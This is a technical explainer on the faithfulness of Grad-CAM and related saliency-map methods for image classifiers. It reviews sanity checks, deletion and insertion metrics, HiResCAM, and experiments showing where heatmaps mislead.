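Selvaraju and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM on adversarial images, which are altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. In one example, VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40 for a photo of a cat and a dog. For the altered photo, it gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, "tiger cat" $6.5\times10^{-17}$ and "boxer" $1.1\times10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM heatmap for "tiger cat" still covered the cat, and the one for "boxer" still covered the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

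There is a less flattering explanation, which is that normalisation hides how little support the network had left for the two animals. The softmax formula makes it possible to recover the difference between two class scores from their probabilities:

$$S_a - S_b = \ln\frac{P_a}{P_b}$$

The score for "airliner" was therefore about 37 higher than the score for "tiger cat" and about 46 higher than that for "boxer". The coloured heatmaps do not show these differences. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) describes the other common normalisation, which sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum, and the heatmaps would not show the differences with that method either.

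Even a map whose cells count mostly against the class can come out bright. Suppose the weighted sum of the feature maps for "zebra" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-2\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The cells add up to −5.9, so in a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the zebra score would be 5.9 below its bias. After the ReLU and normalisation, the top left cell is 1 and the others are 0. A photo with strong stripes and no evidence against "zebra" could give the same heatmap.

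The published figures don't show how much support for the cat and the dog remained after the attack. The attack may have raised the score for "airliner" without greatly reducing the score for "tiger cat". However, "boxer" was more probable than "tiger cat" before the attack, and afterwards the score for "tiger cat" was about 8.7 higher than the score for "boxer". The two heatmaps show no sign of this reversal. The raw scores or the heatmap values before normalisation would be needed to determine how much support remained.

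*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), a paper on adversarial image generation, treats Grad-CAM maps more cautiously. It uses them only as a qualitative guide to location and doesn't treat them as proof that the highlighted regions caused the score. When an attack fails to make its target class the top prediction, the paper interprets the map for that class as showing regions that support the class's score, but not enough to rank it first.

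Raw values can also mislead if the analyst computes gradients from the softmax probability instead of the class score. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) found Grad-CAM heatmaps with values very close to zero, some of which stayed dark even after normalisation. The dark maps appeared when the network was almost certain of its answer, with an output probability close to 1, because the softmax is then saturated and its gradient almost vanishes. The paper suggests removing the softmax, which leaves the class score that the original Grad-CAM uses.

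Later experiments also contradict the idea that Grad-CAM heatmaps generally stay the same under attack. In the examples in *Eigen-CAM*, adversarial noise changed the Grad-CAM heatmaps, while the maps that ignore the class score stayed almost identical. *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM* (Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps before and after an attack on five networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and found that the highlighted region shifted consistently in all of them. A shift isn't necessarily a fault, because the attack changes what the network computes and a faithful heatmap should often change as well. A perfectly stable heatmap could just be tracking the objects in the photo.

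### Random weights and random labels

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It uses no classifier, yet its output can look very much like a heatmap, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They therefore proposed two tests of whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned.

The first test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, working back from the output towards the input. After each step, the analyst draws the heatmap again and compares it with the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if the heatmap for a bird photo stays the same, it can't have come from what the trained network learned about them. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They also ran a version that randomises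 only a single layer.

For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 8, and trained a new network on them. The network could memorise the training set, reaching over 95% accuracy on it, but did no better than guessing on new pictures. An explanation that depends on the link between pictures and labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

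Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass both tests. The Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when the weights were randomized and became more disconnected when the labels were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their images did not change as the weights were randomized, and in the label test Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

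Edges can appear without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a single convolutional filter with random weights, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the neighbouring units are active. In an evenly coloured area, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, the pattern of active units changes and the gradient changes with it, so the object's outline stands out. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they don't prove it.

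The whiskers and stripes in a Guided Grad-CAM picture would look much the same if the network had learned nothing about cats, so they are weak evidence that the network uses those features. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls both Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM essentially edge detectors.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly on one measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two pictures are in brightness, contrast and pattern. When Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare maps on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two guided methods. The label test also provides narrower evidence, because it used only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small greyscale pictures of digits and clothes.

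More recent studies have repeated the weight test on their own classifiers. *BarkNet-Lite* (Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) presents a small convolutional network that identifies 20 tree species from photos of their bark, and *AgroVisNet* (2026) presents one that recognises leaf diseases. In both studies, randomising the output layers and the final stage of the network made the Grad-CAM maps nearly uniform, and the maps did not revert to plain edges.

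### What the randomisation tests leave open

Whether a method passes the test can depend on the pictures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST picture contains only a single digit. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and the trained network's correct heatmap also covers the digit. The two maps then look alike, so the method fails the test even though both maps are correct. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect on ImageNet, where many photos show one centred object.

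Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, each picture combined two ImageNet photos, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked both halves for a random network, but only the espresso for a network trained on the task. The method was sensitive to training on this task, so its earlier failure may have come partly from the choice of pictures. Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM. They accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but warn that comparing a trained network with a random one may be too weak a test to distinguish between methods, because both methods they tried could pass it.

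Whether an explanation method passes a weight-randomization test also depends on the type of data, so a result on one type may not carry over to another. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) studied Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two inputs. On photos, the multiplication copied the object's outline into the map, so the map still looked familiar after the weights were randomized. On sentences, randomizing the weights changed the explanations with or without the multiplication.

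Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, tested the faithfulness of heatmaps by covering regions of photos with blurred copies and measuring how quickly the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients on this test, although it had done much worse in the randomisation test. The researchers give two reasons why the two tests can give conflicting results.

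One is that noise helps a method to pass. SSIM compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are random noise, the covariance is zero on average and the whole factor is close to zero. The maps then count as completely different, which is the best possible result. Gradients of deep networks are often noisy, so they benefit from this. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may be why they did poorly on SSIM, but Binder and colleagues did not test them.

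The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. Binder and colleagues write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part, with its trained weights, and $g$ is the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake behind a fish, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should not highlight the lake before or after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past it, even the class scores can stay similar. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

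The same reasoning applies to Grad-CAM. When only the layers above the chosen convolutional layer are random, the feature maps are the same as before and only their weights differ. If every filter outputs zero in the upper right corner, the heatmap stays dark there whatever the weights are. The two heatmaps should therefore be somewhat similar.

A faithful explanation method must pass a randomisation test, provided that the randomisation changes how the network handles the picture. But passing doesn't show that a method is faithful, because the test checks only whether the heatmap changes, not whether the original heatmap was right. A program that drew random noise, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass, and so would a method that always explained the wrong class. Grad-CAM passes, but experiments with networks that cannot use part of the picture have shown that it can still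 highlight that part.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion tests check whether the highlighted pixels matter for the output. In the deletion test, the analyst removes pixels from the brightest part of the heatmap to the dimmest and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a lower area is better. The insertion test starts from an empty or strongly blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a higher area is better.

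Suppose a zebra photo is divided into four equal parts, and the striped part matters most to the network. If a heatmap ranks the stripes first, deleting the parts in ranked order might lower the zebra probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an area under the curve of 0.275. If another heatmap ranks the stripes last, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, which gives an area of 0.725. These areas also depend on the network and the photos, so they mean little unless they are compared with a baseline, usually the area from deleting parts in random order.

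On the tree-bark classifier, Grad-CAM did only modestly better than a random order. Over 200 photos, Ali and colleagues measured deletion areas of 0.298 for Grad-CAM and 0.342 for the random order, and insertion areas of 0.476 and 0.354. The deletion result varied widely (±0.154). If that figure is the standard deviation over the photos, the average difference is too large to be due to chance in sampling, but it is a poor guide to any single heatmap.

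Ali and colleagues expected a small gap because the evidence for a species is spread over the whole trunk. If every patch of bark shows the same cracks, the network can still recognise the tree without the patches that are brightest on the heatmap. This explanation is plausible, but a mediocre heatmap would also produce a small gap, and the test can't distinguish between the two. Ali and colleagues also state that their 7 by 7 grid cannot resolve individual cracks. The results are therefore better evidence that the network uses the trunk than that it uses particular features of the bark.

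The gap was much larger for a classifier of hand signs, where the evidence is in one part of the image. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion area of 0.081 for Grad-CAM against 0.211 for the random order, and an insertion area of 0.888 against 0.605. On leaf diseases, where the leaf fills most of the picture, *AgroVisNet* reports insertion areas of 0.932 for Grad-CAM and 0.925 for Grad-CAM++, against 0.902 for random. Even a random selection of pixels soon contains enough leaf for the network to recognise the disease, so no heatmap can do much better.

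In some cases Grad-CAM did not beat the random order. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested classifiers of silicon wafer defects. On a ResNet, the deletion area was 0.486 for Grad-CAM and 0.498 for random. On a DenseNet, it was 0.544 for Grad-CAM and 0.508 for random, so removing the highlighted pixels lowered the probability more slowly than removing random ones. The paper concludes that the highlighted pixels contained almost no information about the prediction beyond chance.

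A random order is also a weak baseline. It scatters the missing pixels across the picture, whereas ordering them by heatmap removes or restores whole connected areas. A map that always highlighted the centre of the photo might well beat a random order on datasets where the object is usually in the middle. Beating random therefore shows that a heatmap contains some relevant information, but not that it closely matches what the network uses.

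### Where these curves mislead

In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) identified two weaknesses in the tests. One is that the tests use only the heatmap's ranking of the pixels, not their values. A map with a single intense spot and a map with a broad glow get the same result if they rank the pixels in the same way, though a viewer would probably draw different conclusions from them.

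The other, more serious weakness is that a photo with half its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may react to the damage itself. If the zebra probability drops after deletion, the cause may be the lost evidence or the black holes themselves. *Poly-CAM* (2022) and many earlier papers replace the pixels with a blurred version of the photo, which looks more natural but doesn't remove the problem.

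Because of these weaknesses, a deliberately wrong map can score well. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) introduced maps called SHAPE, designed to attack the tests. On average, they scored better than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ in both deletion and insertion on each of three networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and VGG-16). *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes another example, Fake-CAM, which gives plainly incorrect explanations but can outperform leading methods on existing measures. The review also finds that faithfulness tests often disagree on how to rank the same methods.

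Retraining is one way to deal with the unnatural pictures. The analyst removes the most highlighted pixels from every training picture, trains the network again and measures how much accuracy it loses. Because the retrained network has learned from damaged pictures, the holes should no longer disrupt its predictions. But it may also have learned to use evidence that the original did not use, so the result shows how much information the removed pixels contained, which is not quite the same as how much the original network relied on them.

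Researchers disagree about what to do when the measures are this unreliable. *Poly-CAM* recommends never using them as a substitute for looking at the heatmaps, and calls visual assessment the gold standard. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, and the edge detector that passes for an explanation is a good reason to side with them. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* holds that only a mathematical proof can establish the accuracy of an explanation method. A proof avoids the problem of damaged pictures, but it applies only to the architectures it covers and to its own definition of what a network "uses". For most networks, imperfect experiments are still the only evidence.

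### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the way of removing pixels affects the result. They tested seven explanation methods on 116 MRI scans, each of a single breast, using a vision transformer that classifies scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They removed patches in four ways. Three filled the patch with black, white or the lowest value in the scan, and the black and white values were far outside the scans' range. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the attention layers, so the network receives nothing from it and no artificial patch replaces it.

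The table gives the deletion areas for Grad-CAM, Gradient Attention Rollout (which combines gradients with the attention weights of all layers) and a random order. Lower values are better.

| How the patches were removed | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.355 |
| White | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.409 |
| Lowest value in the scan | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.476 |
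| Attention masking | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM's own result hardly changes from row to row, and nearly all of the difference comes from the random order. With black filling, removing random patches ruined the prediction almost as fast as removing the highlighted ones, probably because the network reacted to the black patches themselves. With attention masking, the same heatmaps did far better than the random order. An analyst who had used only black filling would have concluded that Grad-CAM was no better than chance on this model.

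A similar cause might partly explain the poor results on silicon wafers. It can't explain them fully, because the wafer study's procedure could detect a useful heatmap on at least one of the networks. Attention rollout, a related method that doesn't use gradients, had a deletion area of 0.221 on a transformer, against 0.480 for a random baseline.

Which of the two best methods ranked higher also depended on how they were tested. With attention masking, Grad-CAM did slightly better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621), while Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better when Poolpol and colleagues counted only the first 30% of the deletion steps (0.110 against 0.117). The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so neither method is clearly better.

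Comparisons can also mislead when one method's maps are specific to a class and the other's are the same for every class. Raw attention weights give one map per scan, whereas Grad-CAM gives a separate map for "malignant". To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes, using absolute gradients instead of the ReLU. Grad-CAM's deletion area (lower is better) then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights and close to the random score of 0.512. On this model, most of Grad-CAM's advantage seems to have come from its information about the class.

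Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout performed about equally well in the tests, but they highlighted noticeably different areas on scans without a lesion. A doctor who saw both maps could not tell from these test results which one to believe.

The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation should be faithful to a weak model too, but they leave open whether the ranking would hold for a stronger one. They recommend attention masking as the most principled way to remove a patch, but it works only in transformers. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, which need a number at every pixel, so the analyst still has to choose values to replace the removed patch.

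## Why can Grad-CAM highlight a region that the network ignored?

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, averaged over all positions, but later layers may use that map differently in different parts of the photo. The heatmap can therefore be bright in a place that had no effect on the class score or lowered it. Each cell of the heatmap's grid also depends on a much larger area of the photo than the block it colours. Even a region that raises the score for a class may not make that class more probable.

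### What the average hides

Suppose a filter responds to stripes, and a photo has stripes at the top left and the bottom right. The feature map $A$ and the gradients $G$ of the zebra score are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradients average 0.5, so the Grad-CAM map is

$$0.5\,A=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

After normalisation, both striped cells have the value 1 and look equally important. But the gradient at the bottom right is zero. If the layer above is linear, the top left cell adds $3\times1=3$ to the score and the bottom right cell adds nothing.

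With different gradients, the second bright patch can even mark evidence against the class:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The average is again 0.5, so the heatmap is the same as before, but now the top left cell adds 9 to the zebra score and the bottom right cell subtracts 3. A third network with a gradient of 0.5 in every cell would also produce this heatmap, and it is the only one of the three in which the two patches count equally.

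Averaging can also hide a region that the network used. If the gradients are 1 and −3 in the top row and zero in the bottom row, their average is −0.5. Both striped cells become negative and the ReLU removes them, although the top left cell adds 3 to the score. The −3 belongs to a cell without stripes, so it contributes nothing to this photo's score, but it still lowers the average.

Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this fault in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They point out that a single weight can only rescale a feature map or reverse all its signs, so it cannot strengthen one cell relative to another, even where their gradients differ.

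### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's method, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient in the same cell and then adds up the maps:

$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\Big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication cell by cell. In all three examples with faulty heatmaps, only the top left cell stays bright.

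For networks that end in a single linear layer, Draelos and Carin prove that this map matches the calculation of the score. Such a layer can have a separate weight $w_{ij}^k$ for every cell of every feature map:

$$S_c=\sum_k\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}^k A_{ij}^k+b_c$$

The gradient with respect to a cell is its weight, so the HiResCAM value at position $(i,j)$ before the ReLU is $\sum_k w_{ij}^k A_{ij}^k$, which is this position's whole contribution to the score. The values of all positions add up to $S_c-b_c$, and the bright cells are exactly those that raised the score. Draelos and Carin compare this to a regression $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ are the inputs' contributions to one prediction.

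Cai (2025) derives the same formula from game theory in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*. A player's Shapley value is its share of a joint payoff, calculated by averaging what the player adds across all the orders in which the players could join. If the players are the grid positions and the payoff is a linear approximation of the class score, each position's Shapley value is its HiResCAM value before the ReLU.

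Cai also gives an argument for averaging the gradients. Individual gradients can be noisy or close to zero, while the feature maps reliably preserve the layout of the photo, so using one weight per map keeps more of that layout. However, a cell's brightness may then no longer correspond to its contribution.

### Which networks are affected

Grad-CAM avoids this problem at the last convolutional layer of networks that have average pooling directly before the final linear layer. At that layer, all cells of a feature map have the same gradient, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples of such networks. Grad-CAM can still highlight a region that these networks ignored if the analyst applies it to an earlier layer.

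VGG has several fully connected layers after its feature maps, so neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to highlight only regions the network used. HiResCAM does not always do better on these networks. When Cai gave VGG-16 only the highlighted parts of each photo, its confidence fell by an average of 25.1% with HiResCAM and 22.4% with Grad-CAM++, which, like Grad-CAM, uses one weight per map. This measure tends to favour maps that cover more of the photo, so it does not settle which method is more faithful.

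Draelos and Carin compared the methods on versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that they built without average pooling, so that HiResCAM would be exact. They used the 1,449 validation photos of PASCAL VOC 2012 and measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations that contributed to the score. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, which follows from the proof.

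Draelos and Carin then showed crowd workers pairs of heatmaps from the modified ResNet, without telling them which method had made each one. For dogs, 71% of answers rated the Grad-CAM highlight as bigger, and 14% rated the HiResCAM highlight as bigger. Grad-CAM seemed more focused on the dog in 53% of answers, and HiResCAM in 26%. Potted plants were an exception, with 68% of answers rating the HiResCAM highlight as bigger. In one photo of a potted plant, Grad-CAM marked only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the picture.

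Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines. On the modified ResNet, the overlap was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM overemphasises certain feature maps that happen to cover more of the object. On these networks, Grad-CAM would therefore score higher than HiResCAM on a localisation test, even though it is known to be less faithful.

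Draelos and Carin show two chest scans in which a network detected lung abnormalities. The HiResCAM maps highlighted the lungs, but the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the body wall and the heart. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might wrongly conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

### A classifier that cannot use the bottom of the photo

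Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the fault on a network built so that part of the photo could not affect its output. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. They then fixed at zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows of each map to the first fully connected layer, so only the top five rows can affect the class scores. By tracing the connections back to the photo, they found that the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot influence the output.

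The network still classified photos well after training on ImageNet. It ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of the validation photos, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask, and ranked it first for 66.5%, compared with 71.5%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy was small because ImageNet photos are usually centred on the object.

Two image sets, STACK-MIX and STACK-GEN, each contain 100 pictures, one for each of 100 animal classes. In STACK-MIX, the bottom strip of each picture comes from a second photo of the same class. STACK-GEN contains generated pictures of one animal on top of another of the same kind, cropped so that one of them lies mostly in the unused strip.

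The table gives a heatmap's norm within the strip as a percentage of its norm over the whole map. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values. Two of the methods in the table choose the weights differently. XGradCAM rescales the gradients by the activations before averaging, and Opti-CAM searches for the weights by optimisation.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
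| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGradCAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An evenly bright map would score 49%, the square root of 0.24, because these percentages are not shares of the total brightness. Grad-CAM's maps were therefore considerably dimmer in the strip than elsewhere, but the correct value is zero. Anyone who saw the lower animal light up would naturally assume it had helped the network choose the class.

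The cause is the same as in the first example above. A filter that responds to fur responds to both animals. Its gradients are zero in the lower rows, but if the gradients in the upper rows are positive on balance, the average is also positive, and Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by it. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients and still highlighted the strip, which suggests that the problem comes from using one weight per map rather than from the gradients. Eigen-CAM does not use the layers above the feature maps, so the mask cannot affect its heatmap.

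The experiment shows that the error persists after training and can occur in a reasonably accurate classifier. It does not show how often Grad-CAM misleads on ordinary networks, because an ordinary VGG does not have whole rows of zero weights.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler network with one convolutional layer, one pooling step and one linear layer. This network cannot use the lower half of its feature maps, but apart from this restriction its weights are random. If it has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including in the lower half. The guaranteed minimum for each heatmap cell increases with the brightness of the corresponding image patch.

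The theorem concerns only an average over random, untrained networks. In these networks, the weights of the feature maps are as likely to be negative as positive, so a given cell in the lower half is positive before the ReLU in only about half of them. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves an average above zero. The evidence that the problem persists after training comes from the masked VGG.

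### The area behind each cell

Despite its perfect result in the table, HiResCAM's heatmap may not accurately show which pixels the network used. Each cell in a deep layer depends on a wide area of the photo, called its receptive field. A 3 by 3 filter in the first layer covers 3 by 3 pixels. A 3 by 3 filter in the second layer covers 3 by 3 cells of the first, which together cover 5 by 5 pixels. Each pooling step doubles the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells, so the receptive field grows faster in later layers. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, it measures 196 by 196 pixels, most of a photo that is 224 pixels wide. But enlarging the heatmap places each cell's value on a block of only about 16 by 16 pixels.

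In the masked network, the five usable rows of the grid cover the top 80 pixel rows after enlargement, but their values depend on the top 170. A paw at pixel row 150 could raise the class score through a cell in the fifth row, and the heatmap would highlight the area around pixel row 72.

HiResCAM is zero in the nine masked rows of the grid, so its enlarged map is always dark over the bottom 61% of the image. Only the bottom 24% has no influence on the class score. The 37% above that is dark even though it can affect the score. A dark area in a HiResCAM map can therefore contain pixels that the network used, even when the map is correct for every cell of the grid.

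Draelos and Carin consider the enlargement acceptable because convolutional networks usually preserve spatial relationships. This is partly right, since a cell's block lies near the centre of its receptive field, and the central pixels can reach the cell by more paths through the layers than those at the edge. The enlarged map is a reasonable rough guide, but its borders are too imprecise to show whether a network used the rim of a tumour or the tissue beside it.

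Applying HiResCAM directly to the pixels would avoid the enlargement. This is the same as an older method called Gradient × Input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient. Draelos and Carin advise against it because its maps are too noisy to distinguish between classes in practice.

### Evidence that raises every score

Even a cell that raises the class score may have no effect on the network's choice, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In the earlier two-class example, zebra had a score of 8 and horse had 7. If dry grass in the photo adds 3 to both, the scores become 11 and 10, and the zebra probability is still 0.73. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both highlight the grass anyway, because it has a positive gradient for "zebra". The heatmap correctly shows what raised the zebra score, but it misleads anyone who wants to know why the network chose "zebra" over "horse".

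More generally, if a quantity $t$ is added to every class score, the softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c+t)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j+t)}=\frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

But the gradient of the class score changes from $\partial S_c/\partial A$ to $\partial S_c/\partial A+\partial t/\partial A$. If $t$ depends on the photo, the heatmap changes too. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) pointed out that this method can change the gradients of class scores arbitrarily without changing the network's loss, the error that training minimises.

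Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on VGG19. Their altered network gave exactly the same probabilities as the original, but its Grad-CAM heatmaps for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog all highlighted the upper left corner. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. Lerma and Lucas add that a similar distortion could conceivably arise by accident, because training does not penalize something that does not affect the loss.

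Computing the gradients from the probability instead of the score would solve this problem, and *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that some implementations of Grad-CAM do this. Two analysts who both report a Grad-CAM map may therefore have calculated different things.

Cai worked out how the two kinds of map are related. Let $M_c$ be the Grad-CAM map for class $c$ before the ReLU, computed from the score. The map computed from the probability is

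$$M_c^{\text{prob}}=P_c\sum_{k\ne c}P_k\,(M_c-M_k)$$

The probability-based map is a weighted sum of the differences between the map for the chosen class and the maps for all the others. With only zebra and horse, it is the zebra map minus the horse map, multiplied by $0.73\times0.27=0.20$, so the grass disappears. In one of Cai's examples, a photo of a cat and a boxer dog, the score-based map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the probability-based map did not.

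The same formula explains why a map computed from probabilities can be dark when the network is almost certain, since every other $P_k$ in the sum is then close to zero. ResNet-18 gave the correct class a probability above $1-10^{-15}$ for a photo of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, and only the score-based map highlighted the animal.

Cai proposes explaining the sum of the class score and the logarithm of the class's probability. This worked in both examples. However, the sum still contains the raw score, so a quantity added to every class score would change the heatmap.

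### Similar maps for different classes

Similar classes share more evidence than unrelated ones. Hooves are evidence for both "zebra" and "horse", so a map for either class may highlight them. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how much this matters by drawing two heatmaps for each photo, one for the class the network scored highest and one for the class it scored second highest. They measured the overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in each map. A heatmap method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%.

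On ImageNet photos, Grad-CAM failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large, a more recent convolutional network. On DenseNet-201, it passed when Williamson and colleagues used the last convolutional layer but failed when they used the normalisation layer just before the average pooling. They attribute the difference to the small number of active feature maps in the convolutional layer, which averaged fewer than 20 per class and varied with the class. But DenseNet also sends the outputs of earlier layers directly to the classifier, so a map from the last convolutional layer covers only part of the evidence.

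HiResCAM would not solve this problem. In networks with average pooling, it gives the same heatmaps as Grad-CAM at the layer before the pooling, so the overlap would be the same.

A heatmap can fail the test and still be correct. The network's first and second choices are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, and most ImageNet photos show only one main object. If both scores depend on the dog's head, faithful maps should highlight the head for both breeds. But the failure does show that the maps are a poor guide to why the network preferred one breed to the other.

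CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, removes the shared part of the evidence. It first identifies the three classes that the network most often confuses with the chosen one and averages their gradients. It then subtracts from the chosen class's gradient $g$ the part that points in the same direction as this average $\bar g$:

$$g_\perp = g-\frac{g\cdot\bar g}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}\,\bar g$$

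Suppose the zebra score has a gradient of 2 for stripes and 2 for hooves, and the average gradient of the confused classes is 0 for stripes and 2 for hooves. Subtracting the average from the zebra gradient leaves 2 for stripes and 0 for hooves, so the heatmap shows only the stripes.

CASE was designed to reduce the overlap, so it is not surprising that it passed the overlap test on all four networks. Williamson and colleagues also removed the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On this test, CASE was not significantly better than Grad-CAM on any network. On VGG-19, the drop was 0.132 for CASE, 0.133 for Grad-CAM, 0.147 for Score-CAM and 0.154 for LayerCAM. Removing shared evidence, such as the hooves, can lower the confidence more than removing the details that separate two classes. These results are no evidence that CASE is more faithful overall, but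 it may be more useful for a question about two particular classes.

*Finer-CAM* (2025) lets the analyst adjust how strongly the comparison with a similar class counts. As the comparison gets stronger, the heatmap narrows from the object's rough outline to only the details that distinguish the class.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, compare the chosen class with all the others at once. In the simplest version, the target is the class score minus the average score of the other classes:

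$$\Delta_c=S_c-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\ne c}S_k$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Anything that raises all the scores equally cancels out. Another version subtracts only the highest competing score, and a third uses a smooth average in which the strongest competitors count most. Piland and colleagues designed these targets partly as a defence, because someone can train a model to produce misleading heatmaps without reducing its accuracy.

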